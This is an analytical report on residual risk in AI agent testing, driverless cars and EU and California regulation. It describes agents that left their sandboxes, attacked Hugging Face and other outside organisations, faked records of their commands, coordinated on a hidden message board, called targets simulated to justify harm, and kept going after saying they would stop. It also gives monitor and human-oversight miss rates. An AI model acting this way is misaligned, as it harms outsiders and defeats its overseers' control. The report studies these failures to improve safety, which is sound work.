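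Individual collisions are harder to learn from than these patterns. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo (The Machine Record, *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). The same month, a car in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo (The Machine Record, citing the company's federal report). Both appear in federal data as serious crashes involving a Waymo, although another car started each of them. A raw list of such crashes therefore overstates the harm that driverless cars cause, and it also omits the problems with school buses and construction sites.

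### What standards, reports and permits require

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, requires every company that operates automated cars in the United States to report crashes under its Standing General Order. Deadlines depend on severity, and reports must describe what happened before, during and after the crash. The reporting threshold is low enough that Waymo's reports include minor contact, and 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

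The general order has two large gaps. It does not require every company to report its mileage, or its traffic citations and observed violations of traffic law, though NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required Cruise to report both. Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private, and without reports of violations they may learn about a problem such as the school buses only when somebody films it. Extending both requirements to all operators would add little burden, because the companies already need this information to run their fleets.

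Safety standards for driverless cars rely more on a safety case, a reasoned argument that the car is safe, than on a numerical target. Under UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, a company writes a safety case and keeps checking it against experience after release. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate. In January 2026, a United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving that takes a similar approach, with a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring of cars in use. Waymo also uses a safety case to decide whether to release software, and treats its crash data as a later check on that decision. This approach suits a technology that has not been driven enough miles to measure how often the worst outcomes occur, but it depends on someone independent being able to challenge the argument. Companies' safety self-assessments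 were still voluntary in 2019, when NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate them.

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and it can suspend any of them immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk. It can also restrict a permit to certain roads, as it did for Waymo on freeways. The company must then show that it has corrected the problem. This reverses the burden of proof, as OpenAI's new rule on serious alerts does.

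No study seems to separate the effect of these rules from that of better technology. Waymo's own data cannot separate them either. Its reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, both under California's permits, while Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta fall between them at 71%, 84% and 87%. Differences in traffic could easily hide any effect of state law. Waymo may also improve its software everywhere to satisfy its strictest regulator, and comparing states would then miss the benefit. A better study would follow several companies as different states adopted the same rule at different times, but it would need mileage data from every company.

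A ban's effect is easier to see because it reduces exposure directly. While California's ban lasts, Waymo's driverless cars should not enter any freeway construction zone in the state. But some trips will move from freeways to surface streets, where Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo has not published a comparable rate for freeways, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban will reduce injuries overall.

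## The European Union's rules for testing AI in the real world

Under the European Union's AI Act, a lawful system may still carry some residual risk. The Act's main safety duties fall on the providers of "high-risk" systems, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and the safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Providers must reduce the risk from these systems and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

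### How a provider judges the remaining risk

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires a process that the provider repeats throughout the system's life:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate those risks, along with the risks from foreseeable misuse.
3. Add any risks that emerge from monitoring data after release.
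4. Reduce the risks, first through design as far as is technically feasible, then through controls on what design cannot eliminate, and finally through information and training for users.
5. Judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the whole system.

The order in step 4 matches ISO/IEC's ranking of safety measures. The two judgements in step 5 can differ. If a system has 50 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, the provider might accept each one. But the chance that at least one causes serious harm that year is about 1 in 200.

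The Act sets no maximum for either judgement. Providers must test a system before release against "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but they choose the thresholds themselves, as long as these suit the system's purpose. Showing that a system meets a stricter threshold takes far more trials without a failure.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original draft unworkable and favoured amendments that would take reasonableness and cost into account. The final text partly does this by covering only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. But it still requires providers to reduce those risks as far as "technically feasible" and does not mention cost. Read literally, this is stricter than the British ALARP test, because engineers can nearly always reduce a risk a little further by making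 the system do less.

The provider makes the final judgement, and often nobody else reviews it before release. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessors currently check only biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For products such as medical devices, the body that already assesses the product also checks its AI. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents and investigate later, but a poor judgement about a recruitment system may go unchallenged until somebody complains.

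A technical standard could make these judgements more consistent. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on AI risk management, prEN 18228. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The late arrival of standards is one reason given in the Omnibus for postponing the high-risk duties. Even a finished standard may not set a numerical limit for acceptable risk. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria.

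### Human oversight

Article 14 uses human oversight to address some of the risk that other measures leave. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness may not help much. Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a provider assumed that its overseers would stop 90% of harmful outputs and they stopped only 13.6%, more than eight times as many would get through as the provider expected. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, but a provider could measure its overseers' rate with an experiment like Anthropic's and include the result in its judgement of residual risk.

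### What the Omnibus postponed

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products in Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per member state | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Testing in real-world conditions | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

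Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms that the testing rules took effect in August 2026. The safety requirements that the tests are supposed to check apply much later. Until December 2027, a company can release a new recruitment system without following Article 9, so it may see little reason to accept the conditions of a formal test. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

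### Regulatory sandboxes and real-world tests

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme, not a computing environment like the sandboxes that contain agents. Under Article 57, a company and an authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time before release. The authority can suspend the work if it finds a significant risk and no effective way to reduce it. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for damage to others. Article 58 leaves the detailed arrangements to the Commission, and Article 59 allows some public-interest projects to reuse personal data collected for another purpose.

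Companies can also test high-risk systems outside these programmes. The main conditions, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* and the rest of the same article, are as follows:

- **Plan and approval:** The company submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
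- **Registration and time limit:** The company registers the test in an EU database. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.
- **Consent:** Participants must give informed consent. The police can test without it if asking would defeat the purpose, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.
- **Oversight and reversibility:** Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
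- **Incidents:** The company reports any serious incident and reduces the risk immediately. If it cannot, it suspends the test until it can, or ends it.

Under *Article 61*, participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the company must explain how they can ask it to reverse or disregard a decision. The authority can inspect a test without warning, order changes to it, or stop it.

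Approval by silence looks like the weakest condition. The Omnibus acknowledges that member states have been slow to set up their authorities, and an understaffed authority could approve a dangerous test by failing to read the plan. The time limit also does little to cap exposure, because it does not restrict how much a system does each day, and OpenAI's agents needed less than three days to break into Hugging Face.

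Consent protects only participants. The Act defines a test subject as someone who takes part in the test, so a company would not need permission from a stranger whom an agent might contact or a pedestrian whom a driverless car might hit. Reversibility would protect outsiders better because it limits the severity of an error no matter who suffers it. However, it only helps when the error can be undone, as when an employer reconsiders a rejected application, and a collision cannot be.

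The Omnibus seems to reflect this. It extends Article 60 from the Annex III uses to medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I, and a new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of products in Section B, which includes cars, aircraft and now machinery. Article 60a keeps the time limit, consent and incident reporting but omits the reversibility condition and registration in the EU database. However, the company must agree the plan with an authority, whose silence does not count as approval. That seems a reasonable trade-off for systems whose errors can be irreversible, though outsiders may find it harder to learn that a test is under way.

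### The research exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exempt work must still comply with other EU law. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research.

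The Act's definition of real-world testing can exclude tests that affect the real world. It covers temporary tests of a system "for its intended purpose", outside a laboratory or simulation, that aim to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. AISI left its agents connected to the internet to measure their hacking ability, not their compliance with the Act. The same test in an EU country would probably fall outside the definition, no matter how many strangers the agents contacted.

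It is also unclear how far the Act covers AI systems that a developer uses only within its own company. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act usually covers such systems. It applies when a provider supplies a system for its "own use in the Union", and one of its recitals (explanatory notes) treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. However, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that have not yet reached the market, and the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

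Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly. He suggests it would cover a small model trained to study deception under controlled conditions, but not research aimed at improving products. However, his argument concerns models that a company already uses internally, and he accepts that tests before that point arguably fall outside the Act. An agent writing routine code for employees may therefore face more regulation than an agent trying to break into computers in a test.

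### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 places separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives more detail on these duties. Signing it helps a developer demonstrate compliance but does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

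The Code's safety chapter commits developers to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They define their own risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and add a safety margin for uncertainty. Like Article 9, the Code sets no maximum probability of harm. But it applies the judgement during development too, while Article 9 mostly leaves it until release.

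Developers who sign the Code also accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25. If the agents' takeover of the package server, which staff found on July 5, had counted as a serious breach, the report would have been due on July 10, the day before the attack. But the takeover had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI, and the Act does not require developers to report near misses.

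### Applying the rules to an internal test

Suppose that a developer runs a hacking test like OpenAI's, and an agent breaks into another company.

| Duty | Model already on sale in the EU | Unreleased research model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and oversight (Articles 9 and 14) | No, because the test is not a high-risk use | No |
| Testing plan, consent and time limit (Articles 60 and 61) | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
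| Reducing systemic risk (Article 55) | Yes | Unclear |
| Reporting a serious incident (Article 55) | Yes, if the harm is serious enough | Unclear |

The unreleased column matters most for the Hugging Face attack, because nearly all the agents ran on OpenAI's research model. If Article 55 covers only models that are on the market or on their way to it, a developer could avoid its duties by not releasing its most dangerous model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines may narrow this gap, because they treat all versions that a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model. The research model would then fall under the Act if it came from the same run as a product.

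It is also unclear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026) describes a report that the Act may not have required in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident known as "RubyGems". Developers who are unsure whether an incident is serious enough to report have an obvious reason to decide that it isn't.

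The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their summer incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these tests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The AI Office could resolve much of the uncertainty by stating whether it thinks the Act covers an unreleased model once the model's agents have harmed an outsider.

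### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is clearer about internal use. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state, normally every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

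Its reporting rules cover fewer incidents than the EU's. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

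The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so deception is probably the only category that might apply. Some agents faked records of their commands in a test that was not designed to provoke deception, but it would be hard to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. California's suit against OpenAI relies on other laws. California's law covers internal use more clearly than the EU's does, but an agent could break into dozens of companies without triggering a report.

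### Whether such rules reduce incidents

There is no direct evidence yet that the AI Act reduces incidents, since most of its high-risk duties have not started. Studies of regulatory sandboxes have measured outcomes other than harm. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reports that they found less legal uncertainty and more venture investment in financial technology. More investment could increase exposure to harm by bringing more systems into use. Companies also apply to join sandboxes, so participants may have been more careful than other companies from the start.

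Workplace safety offers better evidence. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones it had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The random selection makes it unlikely that differences in how careful employers were explain the result. The study shows that enforcing a rule can reduce harm in established industries, where inspectors know what to look for. The benefit might be smaller for AI agents, whose hazards are less familiar.

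Studies of child-resistant medicine caps in the United States show how much the estimated effect of a safety measure can depend on the comparison used. Viscusi (1984) found no clear reduction in aspirin poisonings beyond the existing trend, and suggested that the caps had made parents less careful. Rodgers (1996) allowed for long-term trends and changes in drug use, and estimated that the caps had cut young children's death rate from prescription drugs by up to 45%. The studies covered different drugs and outcomes, so both could be right. Neither could have credited the caps with the whole fall in poisonings, because some of it would have happened anyway.

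Comparing the number of known incidents before and after a rule takes effect can mislead in either direction. Suppose 20 incidents occur in a year and the public learns of five. A new law then halves the number of incidents to ten, but because it also requires reporting, the public learns of eight. The public count has risen by 60% even though the law worked.

Timing can produce the opposite error, because legislators often act after an unusually bad year. If a test programme averages four incidents a year and has eight in the year before a new rule, the expected number for the following year is still four. The rule would appear to have halved the incidents even if it had no effect.

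The AI Office's powers took effect days after the July 2026 incidents, while OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were pausing tests and adding their own safeguards. A fall in incidents since then could be due to the law, the developers' repairs, better-behaved models or a return to normal after a bad month. Authorities could learn more by randomly choosing which registered real-world tests to inspect, then comparing the number of incidents per test between the inspected and uninspected groups. They already have the power to inspect without warning, so they would mainly need to record their findings the same way everywhere and search for incidents just as thoroughly in uninspected tests.

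## What the cases share and where they differ

Some risk remained in every case, but the cases differ widely in how well anyone can measure it.

| Case | Measures in force | What failed or was missing | What limited the harm | Best number for the remaining risk | Main weakness of that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking tests | Containers without direct internet access, network alerts | Flaws in the package server, no product safeguards, a flagged run that staff let continue | Hugging Face's own detection, possibly chance | Under 1% of the baseline rate with the Codex prompt and software | OpenAI has not published the baseline |
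| Anthropic's hacking tests | Safety training | An open network, a false statement in the prompt, no classifiers or monitoring | PyPI's removal of the package, session limits, one model's decision to stop | About 4 affected runs per 100,000 | Four of the six runs came from one test, and the review missed a set of runs |
| AISI's hacking test | Virtual machines, safety training, general security alerts | Internet left open by choice, no classifiers, no live monitor, no ban on contacting outsiders | A maintainer's refusal, a shutdown within an hour of the alert | 8% of runs | Agents reused each other's work, so the runs were not independent |
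| Coding agents | Approval prompts, written rules, automatic reviewers | Overpowered credentials, approval fatigue | Backups that the agent could not reach | Auto mode missed 17% of 52 overeager actions | Small sample, limited to actions that somebody noticed |
| Driverless cars | Safety drivers, permits, crash reports, recalls | Inattention and disabled braking (Uber), an incomplete report (Cruise), repeated errors after repairs (Waymo) | Permit suspensions, software updates | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | One company's cars, no freeways, no near misses |
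| EU testing rules | Testing plans, consent, time limits, incident reports | Postponed high-risk duties, doubtful coverage of hacking tests | Authorities' power to stop a test, so far unproven | None | Most high-risk duties have not started |

The cases can't be ranked by these numbers, because they measure different things. AISI's 8% is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's 4 per 100,000, but AISI counted any unsanctioned action in two hacking exercises with the internet deliberately open. Anthropic counted only attacks on real organisations, across every run that might have had internet access, including many in which the agent may never have looked for it. The figure for coding agents is a share of actions that a reviewer missed, and the one for cars is a comparison with people.

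### Which measures made the most difference

Most of the large reductions come from replays and simulations. Evidence from real events is much more limited, and some of it conflicts with those results.

| Type of measure | Real events | Replays, simulations and experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation and access limits | Agents got around OpenAI's repaired server in under two days | A server-side gate refused every destructive request that reached it |
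| Clear instructions | No measurement | A prohibition cut attacks from 69% to 0% of replays for Opus 4.7, and from 100% to 12% for Mythos 5 |
| Monitors | AISI's alert came 55 to 85 hours after the misconduct began | Auto mode would have blocked 7% to 66% of actions, depending on the incident |
| Training | Safety training did not prevent the 2026 attacks | Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 60% of runs (Mythos 5) to 0.3% (Mythos 5.1) |
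| Human oversight | A maintainer refused malicious code, but Uber's safety driver looked up too late | Paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Legal duties | Random inspections cut workplace injuries by 9.4%, but there is no figure for AI | No measurement |

Isolation should be the most reliable measure, because an agent cannot harm anyone through a route that does not exist, but it has to cover the right route. AISI's sandbox held. Bhushan (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the problem was that the agent's "available capability was simply broader than its intended authority". Narrower permissions would have helped with that, but a stronger sandbox would not. The same is true of the token that let a coding agent delete PocketOS's database.

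Explicit prohibitions worked surprisingly well for a measure that takes so little effort, given that ISO/IEC rank information for users last. They seem to work in most runs but fail in a minority, so they are worth using alongside other measures. Informing a model of the facts does much less. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they replayed often continued the attack in conditions where the same models, if asked, said it would harm real people. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

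A model's stated intentions are no better as a safeguard. Anthropic asked its research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated that it would not. In 210 of those 225 cases, it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

Multiplying failure rates from separate experiments can understate the combined risk, because two safeguards may fail for the same reason. If a prohibition leaves 12% of attacks in one experiment and a monitor misses 17% in another, multiplying the rates gives an estimate of about 2% getting past both. But the argument a model generates to justify breaking the prohibition may also lead the monitor to approve the attack.

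The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is also large, but some of it may be because the newer model is more likely to suspect it is being tested. OpenAI's models got worse over successive releases in the same simulation, so newer models are not always safer.

People did best when they faced a single unusual request and had some reason to distrust it. They did worst after a long stretch in which nothing had gone wrong, as with Uber's driver and the testers late in a session. Adding more routine approvals would probably achieve little.

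### Where the remaining risk comes from

Some of the risk comes from flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI was unaware of the holes in its package server. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Training can create such flaws too. In about 1 in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model correctly judged that the website or application was simulated and called reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour acceptable for that reason. Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards assuming a setting is simulated when they are unsure, because they practised mostly in simulated ones.

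Configuration errors explain Anthropic's open network, some of AISI's impossible tasks and the PocketOS token's excessive permissions. These errors are easy to correct once somebody looks for them, but they can spread through suppliers. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that one of Meta's models also attacked another company during testing, after a similar misconfiguration. Irregular, which built Anthropic's test environments, was also testing Meta's model. A developer that checks only its own systems would miss such an error.

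All three AI testing programmes ran without safeguards that the models' ordinary users have, and Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking. Operators may have good reasons for removing safeguards, but the resulting risk is the easiest to anticipate, because they know exactly what they have removed and can ask before the test what else will do the same job.

Human lapses are more varied. Uber's driver was bored, OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged an alert, and Cruise's managers were preoccupied with their company's reputation. More training in vigilance might help the driver a little, but it would do nothing about a company's reluctance to report bad news. For the on-call staff, a more promising measure is to stop the run by default unless somebody can justify continuing.

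Finally, safety measures can become inadequate as models grow more capable. AISI had accepted open internet access for weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. An annual review is too slow when developers replace models every few months, so existing measures should be reassessed for each new model.

### Can engineering prevent such accidents altogether?

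The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, in which several small faults combined in a way that the operators could not understand in time. Perrow identified two properties that make this likely:

- **Interactive complexity:** Parts of the system affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see.
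- **Tight coupling:** One event follows another with so little slack that nobody can step in.

A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. Adding safeguards may not help a complex, tightly coupled system much, because each one adds new parts and interactions. Perrow wanted designers to simplify systems or build in slack, and he thought society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, whose worst accidents he considered intolerable.

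Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this theory, which they called "high-reliability organisations". On an aircraft carrier, young crews with high turnover land jets on a moving deck, yet have few serious accidents. The researchers credited leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training and a willingness to let whoever is closest to a problem act on it. For example, even a junior member of the deck crew can halt a landing.

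The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal, where high-reliability theory should do well because the military gave safety a high priority, could afford many backups and had never had an accidental nuclear war. Sagan still found a long series of near misses in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, radar operators reported a missile heading for Florida because a test tape of a simulated attack was running just as a satellite came over the horizon.

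Safeguards contributed to some of the danger that Sagan found. In 1968, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near an early-warning base in Greenland. It had been circling there so that commanders could check on the base if they lost contact with it. A crash into the base itself might have looked like the attack that the bomber was there to rule out. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He added that organisations often learned little from near misses because their members had reasons to play them down.

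Perrow's theory fits the 2026 incidents only in part. OpenAI's test was complex. The package server was there so that agents would not need direct internet access, but it became both their way out and their meeting place. There was also plenty of slack, since the attack came nine weeks after the first warning sign and two weeks after the flagged run. Anthropic's incidents look more like what Perrow called component-failure accidents, in which parts fail in a sequence that designers could have foreseen, because the danger of giving an agent with hacking skills a hard task and an open network is easy to understand.

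The PocketOS accident, the smallest of the cases, most closely matches Perrow's account of accidents. A credential mismatch, a token with unexpected permissions and backups stored with the original data combined within nine seconds. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions provides the kind of slack Perrow recommended.

High-reliability theory doesn't describe the cases very well either. In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to its source and still let the run continue, which is roughly the opposite of what an aircraft carrier's crew would do. OpenAI's new rule that an unexplained serious alert leads to a pause is much closer to carrier practice. Waymo comes nearest to a high-reliability organisation, with a low crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles, though its cars kept passing stopped school buses after a correction. The Berkeley researchers studied organisations that were already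 reliable, so their work can't show that a less reliable one would improve by copying them. Carrier crews have also had decades to practise with similar aircraft, while an AI laboratory may get a new model every few months.

Some safety engineers reject the choice between the two theories. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method that treats people, organisations and machines as one control structure, and looks for accidents where control breaks down. On this view, the important question about OpenAI is why the leaders of incident response never heard that a team had discovered the message board in May. That is a broken feedback loop, which a company can repair without simplifying its network.

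Most of the harm in these cases was avoidable with measures that existed at the time, so the cases are weak evidence that such accidents are inevitable. Later incidents will be a better test. Management is still the main problem if they come from open networks and ignored alerts, but Perrow's pessimism will look more justified if they come from unplanned interactions between parts that all work as intended. Large groups of fast agents on shared servers are a likely source of such interactions.

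### Whether people use up the safety they gain

The economist Sam Peltzman proposed a different reason to doubt safety measures. A driver who feels better protected may drive faster, giving up some of the added safety for a shorter journey. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he examined devices that American law had begun to require in cars, such as seat belts. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. Peltzman found that changes in behaviour had offset virtually all of this benefit. Some of his data suggested that the devices had saved lives inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

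Later research supports risk compensation but mostly not the claim that it cancels the whole benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated, with no significant increase among people outside the car. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR races and found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, but injuries still fell. A well-known trial in Munich came closer to Peltzman's result. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many crashes as taxis without them, and their drivers took more risks.

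James Hedlund's 2000 review of this research suggests that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, if it affects them, if they have something to gain from taking more risk and if they are free to do so. An AI developer with a sandbox usually meets all four conditions. It knows about the sandbox, relies on it, gets more informative results by removing other safeguards and is free to remove them. Anthropic similarly took extra risk because it relied on isolation that did not exist.

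Railway's delay on deletions probably leads to less compensation, since few customers think about the delay until they need it. Compensation is most likely to cancel a measure's entire benefit when the measure is weak. If a measure cuts the risk per action by only a fifth, a 25% increase in activity brings the total risk back to where it was.

### Fix operations, improve detection or slow down

Many security specialists think that developers should run their tests properly. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were mainly containment failures, and that security basics three decades old still determine the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened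 if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In July it also acknowledged that several additional measures, by itself or its partner, could have prevented them or made them less likely (Defense One, 2026). These remedies are cheap and do not depend on solving how to give a model the right goals.

OpenAI tried to repair the isolation of its agents, but they were back on the internet within two days. Kapoor and Narayanan do not consider the control of agents a solved problem, and they expect it to keep pace with more capable models only if companies invest enough in it. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which matters because known precautions help only if companies use them. Better isolation also does little to reduce the risk from a coding agent whose job is to change a live system.

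Others would hold back autonomy until detection improves. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that nobody can contain what they cannot see. The 2026 record supports her argument. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months, and AISI learned of its own partly by luck. The AI blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, points out that OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board for months during training, and says the company detected this only after the Hugging Face attack.

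OpenAI's own account supports this argument less, because some of its staff had seen agents using the board in May and others in June, yet they did not act. Better detection alone might therefore have changed nothing. Detection is also of little use against a deletion that takes nine seconds. A policy of improving detection first also needs a stopping point, or it could postpone autonomy forever. A developer could, for example, give an agent more freedom only once a monitor catches 95% of planted attacks before they take effect.

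The most ambitious proposal is to slow AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower gains in capability so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, whose review of its own incidents makes the same recommendation. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a more cautious statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI's and Meta's chief scientists among the signatories. The case of AISI's open internet connection is perhaps the best argument for pacing, because the models improved faster than the institute revised its judgement of the risk.

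Critics doubt that a slowdown would work or that the industry should run it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no laboratory can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic itself warned in June that an uncoordinated slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up, and called for a way to verify that rivals had stopped. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves, and notes that the company proposing the slowdown is currently winning the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly answers this by proposing principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps.

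Slower progress would not have closed Anthropic's open network, either. It gives developers time, and the benefit depends on how they use it. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, is more specific about what developers would do. Whenever a model failed an agreed set of evaluations, its developer would stop certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. Such a rule still needs measurements that mean the same thing at every company.

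### What comparable measurement would need

Comparing incident rates starts with counting exposure properly. BTW Media warns against turning Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs into a precise percentage, because the runs differ in model, configuration, date and opportunity to cause harm. It asks which records the company preserved, what period they cover and what rules the search used. The unit of exposure also affects the comparison. Suppose two laboratories each have ten incidents in 10,000 runs, but one's runs last six minutes and the other's last ten hours. The first has one incident per 100 hours and the second has one per 10,000 hours. Developers could publish runs, hours and actions together, and report separately the runs that had a live connection or a task with no solution.

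Serious incidents are too rare to show quickly whether a repair has worked, so near misses are worth counting too. American aviation has collected reports of them since 1976 through a confidential system run by NASA rather than the regulator. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Voluntary reports can't show how often near misses happen, because people choose what to report, but they do help identify hazards. For agents, software could do much of the counting by logging every blocked attempt to leave a sandbox, use a forbidden credential or contact an outsider. Companies would need a common definition of a near miss, because otherwise those with more sensitive logs would look more dangerous.

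Outsiders also need enough access to check the numbers. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation requires the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper investigation, METR would like parts of the training data removed to see how the behaviour changes. The Hugging Face investigation shows how much such work depends on time and data. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and gave them broader data after they pointed out gaps. They first thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one of the attack's main organisers.

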